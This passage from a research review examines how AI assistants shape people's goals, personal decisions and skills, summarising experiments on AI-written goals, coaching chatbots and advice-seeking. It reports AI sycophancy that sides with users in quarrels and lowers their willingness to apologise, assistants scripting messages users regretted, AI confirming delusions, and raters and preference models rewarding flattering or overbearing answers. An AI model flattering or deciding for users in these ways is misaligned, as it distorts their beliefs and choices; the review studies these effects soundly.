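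Both stories depart from her plan, and readers might prefer either to the original. But if the letter clarified her aim, she should be able to say what the new version does that the old one didn't, and she will probably start rejecting suggestions that don't serve that aim. If the letter replaced her aim, she more likely judged it only by whether it was good enough to keep.

One participant in Maier and colleagues' experiment started with the idea of using a car's cameras for video calls. The assistant pointed out that such cameras can work in low light and detect infrared, and the participant turned the idea into a system for spotting threats. This looks like the helpful kind of change, because a relevant fact prompted it and the participant worked out how to use that fact, but nobody asked whether they still cared about video calls.

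Work can be more surprising without serving its purpose better. Fu and colleagues asked 36 designers to make advertisements for a real organisation, with and without an image generator. Five experts from the organisation rated the AI-supported designs as more creative and more "weird", but no more useful or attractive and no better at representing it. Some of their comments described the AI-supported images as too busy. The image generator may have helped designers who wanted to startle people, but there is no sign that it brought the organisation closer to its own goal.

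Some tools are designed to find out what a person wants before they generate anything. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built one that asks clarifying questions and shows what it has assumed about an image, story or video. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a cat's party can see that the tool has added a patio and remove it. People may find it easier to reject the tool's choices when they see them before a polished picture.

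Researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI tool that asks clarifying questions with eight people from their own institution and no comparison group. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. One designer said the questions "highlighted my assumptions". Another participant, who had chosen between options at every step, felt no ownership of the result and no longer knew "if this was what I wanted in the first place". Ratings of ownership varied widely, and some participants linked a weak sense of ownership to having started without an idea of their own.

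A test with eight colleagues can't show how well the tool works, but the two reactions show why a question can either clarify a person's aim or replace it. "What should the party feel like?" leaves the answer to the person. A list of five moods is quicker to answer but may omit the one she had half in mind. For someone with no aim yet, choosing from the list may be a good way to form one.

Few studies measure what people intend before and after they use AI, and none of the experiments in this section did so fully. Doshi and Hauser asked writers whether the story reflected their own ideas, but only after they had finished it. Maier and colleagues recorded people's first ideas and measured how far their final ideas had moved from these, which doesn't show whether people welcomed the change. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied the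 stage at which a person contributes to writing done mostly by AI.

In a better experiment, researchers would ask people, before they see any AI output and again when they finish, what they want the piece to do. They could then show people both answers and ask which they stand by, as in the test proposed earlier for opinions, and compare the results with those of a group working without AI.

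## What happens when AI writes people's personal goals?

A personal goal is of little use unless the person acts on it, whereas an essay or a design is finished when its author hands it over. An assistant could also distort someone's aims most directly when it writes their goals, because it is writing down what they are supposed to want.

### Two theories of what makes a goal work

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory holds that people achieve more with specific, challenging goals than with vague ones, as long as the goals are attainable. A specific goal directs attention, raises effort, helps people persist and prompts them to look for better methods. These effects depend on conditions including feedback, commitment to the goal and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what is required.

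Coaches and managers often use the SMART checklist for goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). Suppose the resident who wants to keep the forest resolves to "do more for it this year". A SMART version might be "I will join the volunteers who clear the paths on four Saturdays before the end of March". This version is easier to plan for and check, but the checklist mostly covers a goal's form, so the goal can pass even if she would rather spend her Saturdays lobbying the council.

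Self-determination theory emphasizes people's reasons for pursuing a goal. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, argue that people need to feel competent, connected to others and autonomous, and that they do worse when circumstances deny them any of these. In their example, a man who loses himself in playing the piano in the evening wouldn't enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if he felt unable to master the piece. According to the theory, people can take on a goal from outside and come to value it, but their motivation is weaker when a goal feels imposed.

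Both theories allow a role for commitment, so they conflict less than they might seem to. They differ most clearly on confidence. AI-written goals should make people more confident if clear, well-sized goals look more attainable, but could make them less confident if people draw confidence from goals they endorse.

### Writing three goals or retyping them

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) compared goals people wrote themselves with goals AI wrote for them, in an experiment with 470 US adults who had not already made New Year's resolutions for 2026. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a short definition of SMART goals and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group retyped, word for word, three goals that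 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from each person's reflection, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

| Average rating | Wrote their own goals | Retyped the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving it (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
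| Expected difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 |

All of these differences except the one for clarity were statistically significant. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the quality of the goals, and human raters found a similar gap in the 90 goals they scored.

Chi and colleagues predicted that people would be at least as confident about the AI's goals as about their own, but people were less confident, even though they expected the AI's goals to be easier. One possible explanation is that people who were asked whether they could finish a goal on time also considered whether they would bother.

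Reactions to the AI's goals varied a lot. The standard deviation for ownership was 1.90 in the AI group and 0.86 in the other group, so some people probably did feel that the AI had written down what they wanted.

### Two weeks later

Two weeks later, 332 people returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of the AI group. On average, people who wrote their own goals reported acting on 1.95 of the three, compared with 1.43 in the AI group. They also remembered their goals more accurately, even though the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have helped people remember them.

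The AI group's sense of ownership over their goals barely changed, averaging 4.19 at the start and 4.23 at the end.

These results show that people pursued the AI's goals less, but not that they achieved less overall, because the survey asked only about the three goals from the first session. Someone who ignored an AI-written goal about saving money might have spent the fortnight practising the guitar, a goal she would have chosen herself. People who wrote their own goals may also have picked things they had already started. Chi and colleagues screened out people with New Year's resolutions but not people with habits or plans under way, and they did not include a comparison group without goals.

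Feeling little ownership of AI-written goals may even have protected people's own goals. People who wrote with opinionated assistants, and analysts whose agents took sides, mostly failed to notice the AI's influence and often went along with it. In this experiment, people knew that an AI had written the goals, tended to feel that the goals weren't theirs, and often didn't act on them. The AI didn't help those people, but it probably didn't distort their goals either. It is harder to tell whether the AI helped the people who did act on its goals or changed what they wanted, because nobody asked what they would have chosen instead.

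### Does ownership explain the difference?

Chi and colleagues argue that people neglected the goals AI wrote for them because those goals didn't feel like their own. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, in this case people's sense of ownership.

People in the AI group felt about 2.03 points less ownership. The reported results imply that, among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with about 0.63 points more commitment. Multiplying these two numbers gives 1.28 points, so the analysis attributes about 84% of the 1.52-point gap in commitment to the difference in ownership. For action, ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect, and the interval around that estimate barely excluded zero.

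The researchers randomised who wrote the goals, but not how much ownership people felt, so the 0.63 figure is only a correlation. Suppose a man writes that his running club was the best part of his year, and GPT-5.2 gives him the goal of finishing a half-marathon. He goes to the club for the company and doesn't care about distance, so he feels that the goal isn't his, doesn't commit to it and doesn't train. The analysis would attribute his failure to train to a lack of ownership, when the underlying problem is that the AI chose the wrong goal.

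Chi and colleagues point out that they measured ownership before anyone could act on their goals, so acting on a goal can't have created the sense of ownership. However, a badly chosen goal could still reduce both ownership and action.

The experiment made badly chosen goals fairly likely. GPT-5.2 had as few as 100 words to work from and was told to write three clearly different goals, covering different areas of life or themes. People who wrote their own could devote all three to their health if that was what mattered to them. The AI's goals also scored 1.38 points lower on how well they reflected what people truly wanted. Chi and colleagues treat this as a result of lost ownership, but it could as easily have caused the loss.

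The study also found that SMART quality didn't explain the differences in ownership, commitment or confidence. This is only weak evidence that quality doesn't matter, because the AI's goals all scored about the same (standard deviation 0.14), leaving little variation to compare with people's motivation.

The experiment does not clearly contradict goal-setting theory. Chi and colleagues say the theory implicitly assumes that people set their own goals, but Locke and Latham say they also considered assigned goals and that a goal's benefits depend on commitment. People were less committed to the goals the AI wrote, so the theory gives little reason to expect the better wording to help.

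### People who doubt themselves

People with low general self-efficacy (one standard deviation below average) lost about 55% more ownership than people with high self-efficacy (one standard deviation above). By the same calculation as before, they lost about 2.5 points, compared with 1.6. They also lost more commitment.

Chi and colleagues warn that these are the people most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals, but the experiment didn't measure who would ask. People who ask for help may also react differently from people who get it unasked. The difference was statistically clear but explained only 1.5% of the variation in ownership.

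The experiment's main limitation is that no participant, whatever their confidence, could edit or reject the AI's goals, as people can with an ordinary assistant. Chi and colleagues suggest that having participants retype the goals, if anything, made the loss of ownership look smaller. But retyping may have made the loss look larger, because copying out somebody else's sentences can feel like an imposed chore.

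Participants also reported their own actions, and it is easier to claim a step towards a vague goal than an exact one. About 29% of them didn't return, although the return rate was similar in both groups. Those who returned had started with similar levels of ownership and commitment to those who didn't.

### Questions that make a goal more specific

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) asked 543 UK adults to choose a goal that mattered to them, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and to make an if-then plan. An if-then plan ties an action to a cue, as in "if I finish work on a Tuesday, I will go straight to the pool".

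The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five chatbots. The simplest worked like a form that explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then left people to write them. Another led people through the task in small scripted steps without using an LLM. The other three followed the same steps but also used GPT-4o. One offered tailored examples, one asked for missing details, such as exactly when someone wanted to achieve their goal, and one did both.

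| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Steps and AI suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Steps and AI feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Steps, suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Feedback made goals more specific and improved plans, while suggestions alone brought no improvement over the scripted steps. Plans were better with the feedback chatbot than with the form, and about half of that improvement came from the script, which didn't need an LLM.

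Better goals didn't make people more committed. Average commitment was 0.26 points lower with the full chatbot than with the form. In the paper's mediation model, the difference was only 0.10 and not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that commitment fell. People who used the full chatbot were significantly less likely to say they intended to act, although that result comes from a single exploratory question.

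A fall in intention isn't necessarily bad. Someone who types "run a marathon" may lose interest when a chatbot asks which mornings she will train, because she realises that she doesn't want to get up at five all winter. In that case, the question has clarified her aim. Schimpf and colleagues consider this explanation, but also suggest that the chatbot may have made people feel less in charge of their goals. They didn't check what participants did afterwards, which might have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

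Even by the larger estimate, commitment fell by only about 6% of the scale, compared with about 25% in the experiment by Chi and colleagues. The two studies differ in many ways, but the comparison fits the idea that people stay attached to a goal they chose, even after an AI has questioned them about it.

### A career coach called Leon

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) followed up with employed adults, nearly all in the UK or the US, who had set three career goals for the coming month. The researchers randomly assigned 517 people to type in their goals without help, to answer written questions about their work and priorities before entering their goals, or to talk to "Leon", a coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Leon covered much the same topics as the questionnaire in a conversation of about 22 minutes,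 then helped people formulate their goals.

Two weeks later, people rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Leon's advantage over no support was statistically significant (0.33 standard deviations), but its advantage over the questionnaire was small and could easily be due to chance. So an AI coach seems to help a little, and a written questionnaire may help about as much.

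That comparison may slightly understate Leon's benefit relative to the questionnaire. The questionnaire group had to spend at least 20 minutes on the task, and 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session were in that group. Those who stayed may have been more persistent than average, which would also help them make progress on their goals. The final analysis covered only 323 people.

Schimpf and colleagues argue that Leon helped by making people feel accountable. People felt 0.43 standard deviations more accountable for their goals after talking to Leon than after the questionnaire. But the paper's title combines results from two comparisons. Leon clearly improved progress only compared with no support, and the analysis didn't show that accountability explained that gain. Accountability did appear to explain a difference in progress between Leon and the questionnaire, but that difference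 was too small to detect. The analysis also has the same weakness as the one for ownership, because nobody randomised how accountable people felt.

The coach didn't make the goals fit people's values any better. The researchers measured self-concordance, which is higher when someone pursues a goal because they enjoy or value it and lower when they pursue it out of guilt or outside pressure. Scores were about the same in all three groups and didn't predict progress. This fits poorly with the view that people act on goals because they endorse them. But everyone had chosen their own goals, so few people may have had goals they didn't endorse. Endorsement may also matter more over months than over two weeks.

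Leon affected which goals people chose. Although the task was to set career goals, 40% of the goals in Leon's group weren't about careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group and 13% in the group with no support. The questionnaire had raised similar topics, so the topics alone don't explain the difference. Leon's instructions were to follow people's own priorities if they resisted the career theme, and many people apparently chose to set other goals.

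The researchers chose the career theme, so this looks more like clarifying an aim than replacing it. People in Leon's group who set at least one goal outside work had higher self-concordance than those who set only career goals, both at the start and two weeks later. However, they weren't randomly assigned to set such goals, and nobody asked whether they already had them in mind.

### Choosing the aim and choosing the words

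An assistant can help people develop a goal while leaving them to decide what to pursue. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, the AI both chose the aims and wrote the sentences, so the results can't show which put people off. If the choice of aim was the problem, an assistant could safely polish a goal someone had already chosen. But if people need to find the words themselves, even a light rewrite could weaken their motivation.

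Chi and colleagues recommend that people write their own draft first and then have the AI suggest revisions. This is sensible, but they didn't test it, and evidence from other kinds of writing is mixed. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites research in which people felt more ownership when AI edited their text than when it wrote the text, and when they worked in its suggestions by hand. But in the car-parts experiment, people felt less ownership when AI rewrote their first ideas, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they felt less ownership when they used suggestions they had asked for.

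People may also prefer the kind of help that leaves them with less ownership. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, had 401 people write about what they were grateful for. Some had an assistant that asked open questions, and others had one that offered to complete their sentences. The questions preserved more ownership, but people rated the completions as easier to use, and their mood improved more with them. Some people didn't notice the questions. Improving someone's mood may be enough for a gratitude exercise, but a goal also has to matter to the person the following week.

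An experiment on editable drafts could start by asking everyone to jot down three things they want to do in the next month, in a line each. Researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- people who turn their own lines into full goals without help;
- people whose lines an AI puts into SMART form, changing only the wording;
- people who receive goals that an AI wrote from a reflection, and can edit, swap or reject them;
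- people who receive goals of the same kind and have to accept them.

Comparing people who wrote alone with those whose lines the AI reworded would show whether the wording matters. Comparing the reworded goals with the compulsory AI goals would show how much it matters who chose the aim. The difference between the two groups given the AI's own goals would show the effect of being allowed to edit. Researchers should compare whole groups, because people who edit heavily probably care more about their goals to begin with. Jotting down the lines could make people more attached to them, but this would happen in every group.

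Chi and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Researchers would have to start with about 250 per group, or 1,000 in all, to have 176 left in each group at the follow-up if the dropout rate were the same.

The follow-up should ask whether people acted on their original lines as well as their final goals, since they may act on one and neglect the other. It should also show people both versions and ask which they would choose now. If people with editable drafts acted on them as often as others acted on goals they wrote alone, and still preferred the drafts to their original lines, the AI would have helped. If they acted on the drafts but wished they had kept the originals, the AI would have distorted their goals, even if they completed many of them.

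## How often do people hand personal and moral decisions to AI, and does it help them?

Researchers decided when people in the goal-setting experiments got an AI's help, but in everyday life people choose when to ask an assistant whether to quit a job, forgive a relative or end a marriage. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In roughly 6% of them, the user asked what to do in their own life. About 27% of those requests concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

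People can ask for advice and ignore it, so asking is very different from handing over a decision. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Sharma and colleagues instead searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that people had stopped using their own judgement.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

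Suppose a man tells an AI assistant about a quarrel with his sister over who should look after their mother. If the assistant says his sister is clearly a narcissist, he may come to believe something it can't know. If he asks whether he is a bad son and accepts the answer, he has let it make a moral judgement for him, and if he then sends his sister a message it wrote, he has let it act for him.

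Sharma and colleagues rated conversations separately for each of these risks, which match the three parts of their definition of situational disempowerment. The possible ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up facts |
| Distorted value judgements | The person regularly asks the AI to decide who is right or wrong | The person systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
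| Distorted actions | The person regularly hands over some significant decisions | The person hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

These ratings measure potential harm, so the man's conversation could be rated severe even if he closed the chat and rang his sister to apologise. To count actual harm, the team looked in the same conversation for signs that someone had acted on a false belief or regretted following the AI.

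To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as technical questions, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these, and the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

They checked the ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales: the three above and four for conditions that might raise the risk, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Of the 350 ratings, 74% matched exactly and 96% were within one level. This agreement is decent, but "within one level" includes moderate conversations rated severe. A test on 50 conversations also can't detect small error rates, which matter a lot when cases are rare. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,000 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would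 make up nearly half of the reported severe cases. The study probably missed some cases too, because the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

### How rare is rare?

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe risks, occurring in 760 conversations per million (0.076%). Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, but each occurred in at least 100 per million. Sharma and colleagues point out that if the same rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

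The team found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 480 conversations per million and to actions in 180 per million. It found no actual distortion of value judgements, but such cases could be missed because people who adopt the AI's view, for example that a sister doesn't deserve forgiveness, have no reason to come back and complain. The team also checked these harm ratings less thoroughly because it had only a handful of clear examples to test them on.

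The risk was much higher in personal conversations. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, as did roughly 5% of those about health or society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The 8% is not comparable with the 0.076% because it includes moderate cases and covers all three risks.

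Ratings also tended to be worse when people were in distress, strongly attached to the AI or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. These people may have fewer alternatives and less energy to question an answer, but we can't tell from a correlation which of these matters.

In most of the flagged conversations, people asked the AI whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and it told them. They seldom argued with its answer.

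### Messages that people wished they hadn't sent

AI most often took over someone's actions by writing a complete script. In one group of conversations, often 50 to 100 exchanges long, people asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis to send, the number of hours to wait before replying, and an estimate of their chances. They copied the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next instruction.

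In about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. The summary of these conversations paraphrases what people wrote, including "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some senders were blocked or rejected.

Regret alone is weak evidence of distortion, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves. If the man's sister replies coldly to an AI-written message, he might regret sending it even if it said exactly what he meant. "It wasn't me" is stronger evidence because it is a complaint about the message itself. But if her reply was warm, he would have less reason to go back and tell the AI he felt that way.

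### Why did the rate rise?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked changes using conversations that people had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 560,000 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe ratings rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The timing of the rise roughly fits the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued for months. If the new models were the only cause, the full change should have appeared soon after people switched to them. People may also have grown more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

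The flagged share could rise simply because people rate different conversations. For example, suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 400 complaints about faulty answers and 30 conversations flagged for potential harm. If a better model prevents 300 of the complaints and those conversations go unrated, the flagged share rises from 3% to 4.3% with no change in the 30 flagged conversations. The share of thumbs-up ratings did rise over the year, from 76% to 84%, which fits this explanation. The flagged share also rose within high-risk topics such as relationships, so a shift toward more personal topics can't fully explain the rise, but fewer complaints within those topics could have contributed. The data can't separate these causes, and the paper doesn't identify which mattered most.

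### What flattery does to a quarrel

Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs through sycophancy (agreeing too readily or flattering them), and much less often by making things up. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was also twice as common when people pushed back against Claude's answer. An assistant gets only one person's account of a quarrel, and a user who objects usually adds more of that account.

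Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case. On average, 51% of the models' answers were that the writer was not at fault. The forum's users can misjudge a conflict, but they are unlikely to have wrongly blamed the writer in half of these cases.

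The team then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In the more realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Half got a model that affirmed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that didn't. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, was about half a point (interval 0.22 to 0.75), or 10%, lower. In the other experiment, 804 people read an imaginary dilemma and a single reply, and willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower among those who read a flattering reply. These figures come from the preprint; the study appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026).

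Both groups in the live experiment talked to an AI, so the result doesn't show what either would have done without one. The flattering model may have made people less willing to apologise, or the other model may have made them more willing. Some participants may also have had good reason not to apologise. The researchers measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and the conflicts were fairly minor.

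The flattery can still reasonably be called harmful, because the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The man in the example could consider his sister's view and still decide that he owes her nothing, but if he decides this because nobody mentioned her view, he might well change his mind when he hears it.

### How approval can train an assistant to agree

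People in both experiments rated the quality of the flattering answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This helps explain a pattern that Sharma and colleagues found in users' ratings of Claude, where conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations showing that the person had adopted a false belief. The thumbs-up rate was well below average only where the signs of harm included regret.

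Approval matters because developers use it in training. They collect people's judgements of an assistant's answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The assistant then answers many questions, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly.

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he was right to hang up on his sister. The assistant could tell him he was right to protect himself, or ask what she might have heard in what he said. If most raters prefer to be told they were right, the preference model learns to score answers that take the user's side higher. The assistant then learns to take sides more often, including with people who behaved badly, even if nobody wanted it to flatter users. The raters never find out whether the brother and sister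 made up, so nothing in the process corrects the mistake.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would push an assistant toward overbearing answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model select the answer it scored highest from larger and larger sets. If 40% of the answers were overbearing, a model with no preference for or against them would pick one about 40% of the time from a set of any size, while a model that always preferred them would pick one 98% of the time from a set of eight.

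The real preference model behaved much more like the neutral one. Choosing from larger sets didn't change the rate of overbearing answers much, so the model neither favored these answers, as users seem to, nor discouraged them. The conversations were artificial, and the AI judge sometimes gave different verdicts on seemingly equivalent answers. This inconsistency would tend to hide a weak preference.

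Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. Anthropic built practice conversations around the ways people push back in relationship discussions, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against written principles. In a test that started from real conversations where earlier models had flattered people, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic doesn't claim the practice conversations caused the improvement.

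### Sometimes people want to be told

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may approve of these conversations because they want someone else to decide. In one of their artificial conversations, someone with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". In one answer, the AI orders the person to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it also says to eat, but adds that the person knows their situation best and asks what sounds doable. Sharma and colleagues class only the bossier answer as disempowering, and the preference model scored that answer higher.

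The bossier answer seems to do little harm. The person chose to hand over a small decision, could easily ignore the reply, and would probably be grateful for it later. The example also shows a weakness in the ratings, because the two answers recommend the same thing and differ mainly in manner. The researchers noticed that their AI judge sometimes rated identical advice differently because of a phrase like "you know best". An assistant could learn to get better ratings by adding that phrase to every answer, without leaving anyone freer to choose.

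The fact that people want to defer to AI is a weaker reason for it to decide for them when the decision depends on their own values. The AI knows roughly as much as the person does about what to have for lunch, but it doesn't know what a man owes his sister. People may still want an answer to that kind of question, and a thumbs up given right after the conversation can't show whether they are glad of the answer a month later.

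### Following advice and feeling no better

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute did follow up with participants later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies.

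Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. The 16-point gap shows how much more readily people act on personal advice better than the 75.6% figure does. Both figures are self-reported and may include people who had already planned to do what the AI suggested.

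Among participants with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. The estimate did lean towards less following at higher stakes, though, and its interval only just included zero. Following advice on a serious problem is also reasonable if the advice is good. A filter blocked potentially harmful replies in this trial, but only 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen one.

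Following the advice did not leave people better off than the hobby group. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a personal matter scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being, perhaps because hobbies are a more cheerful subject. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so the pattern may only mean that people who act on suggestions tend to be doing well.

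The trial had no comparison group that didn't chat. It also couldn't show whether the advice served people's aims, because well-being a few weeks later is a poor measure of that. Someone who tells her employer she is leaving, for example, may feel worse for a month but never regret it. A single 20-minute chat is also unlikely to change anyone's life.

Regular use could have different effects. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For some participants, the AI used their earlier conversations or a questionnaire about their lives. For others, it had no information about them. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personal information did. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving GPT-4o personal details slightly raised the share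 of people who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People don't follow all the advice they are given, including on moral questions. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. This is reassuring about badly argued advice but less so about flattery, because a fluent assistant can usually find a decent reason why the user was right.

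### Help with a decision that is already one's own

Sharma and colleagues' ratings can't show how often AI helps people work out what they want, because a conversation in which Claude helps someone clarify their values is rated "none", the same as one that doesn't involve values at all. The career coach Leon, described earlier, may have helped some people work out what they wanted, since many of them set goals outside the theme they had been given.

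There is some evidence that AI could help people do what they keep putting off. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following such advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice was weaker on adjusting spending after a change in income, and it had retired people draw on their savings too slowly. Following it would help someone who wants a secure old age but never gets round to saving, though it might work against the goals of someone who would rather spend the money now on her daughter's first home.

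AI advice may also help people more when they would otherwise get none. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. In those cases it is unfair to compare Claude with a good therapist or lawyer, but a bad answer also does more damage when nobody else will check it.

Helping someone act on a decision can look much like deciding for them. In another of Sharma and colleagues' artificial conversations, a user and an AI have written a text asking a roommate to pay the bills on time, but the user is now nervous about sending it. One answer tells the user to send it and promises they will feel relieved. The other gives similar reasons for speaking up but also asks what the user is afraid the roommate will say. The preference model again scored the more directive answer higher.

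The assistant can't tell why someone is hesitating to send a text if they say only that they're having second thoughts. If they're only nervous, being told to send it might be the push they wanted. But they may have just remembered that the roommate lost a job last week. They would bring that up if the assistant asked about their second thoughts, but not if it told them to send the text.

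## Can people still work and judge on their own after using AI?

An AI-written text about unpaid bills may settle a dispute with a roommate this month. But if the roommate comes home and wants to talk, the sender has to do it without AI. Months of AI help could affect their ability to do that in several ways. They might learn a new skill or miss the chance to, and they might keep or lose a skill they already had. They might give up sooner when no assistant is there, or become more or less confident in their own reasoning. These outcomes don't always occur together, since someone can keep a skill but stop trusting it.

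People's scores when using an AI don't show how well they would do alone, because those scores reflect the person and the tool together. If an assistant gets 90% of a set of questions right and two people copy its answers, both score 90%, even if one would have scored 85% alone and the other 20%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage records mostly show people using abilities they already have and rarely show whether people are forming new ones. It doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

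### When a lost skill matters

Forgetting how to navigate by the stars, the earlier example of a harmless loss, would matter to a sailor whose GPS failed far from land, or who went to sea partly because she loved navigating that way.

Losing a skill also matters if people need it to check the tool. A programmer who can't read code can't tell whether the AI's code does what she wanted. People also need some skills to learn others. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions.

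People who hand over a task can lose more than the ability to do that task. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* suggests that GPS may have left many people struggling to form mental maps of their surroundings. A review by Cash and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, distinguishes specific skills from broader mental abilities. Most experiments so far test specific skills, so they provide little evidence on whether AI makes people worse at thinking in general.

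For the resident who wants to save the forest, setting out an argument is more like reading code than navigating by the stars, because if she lost that skill, she would find it harder to judge whether an AI's draft matched what she meant.

### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the Anthropic trial of 52 software engineers mentioned at the start. None of the engineers had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

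According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

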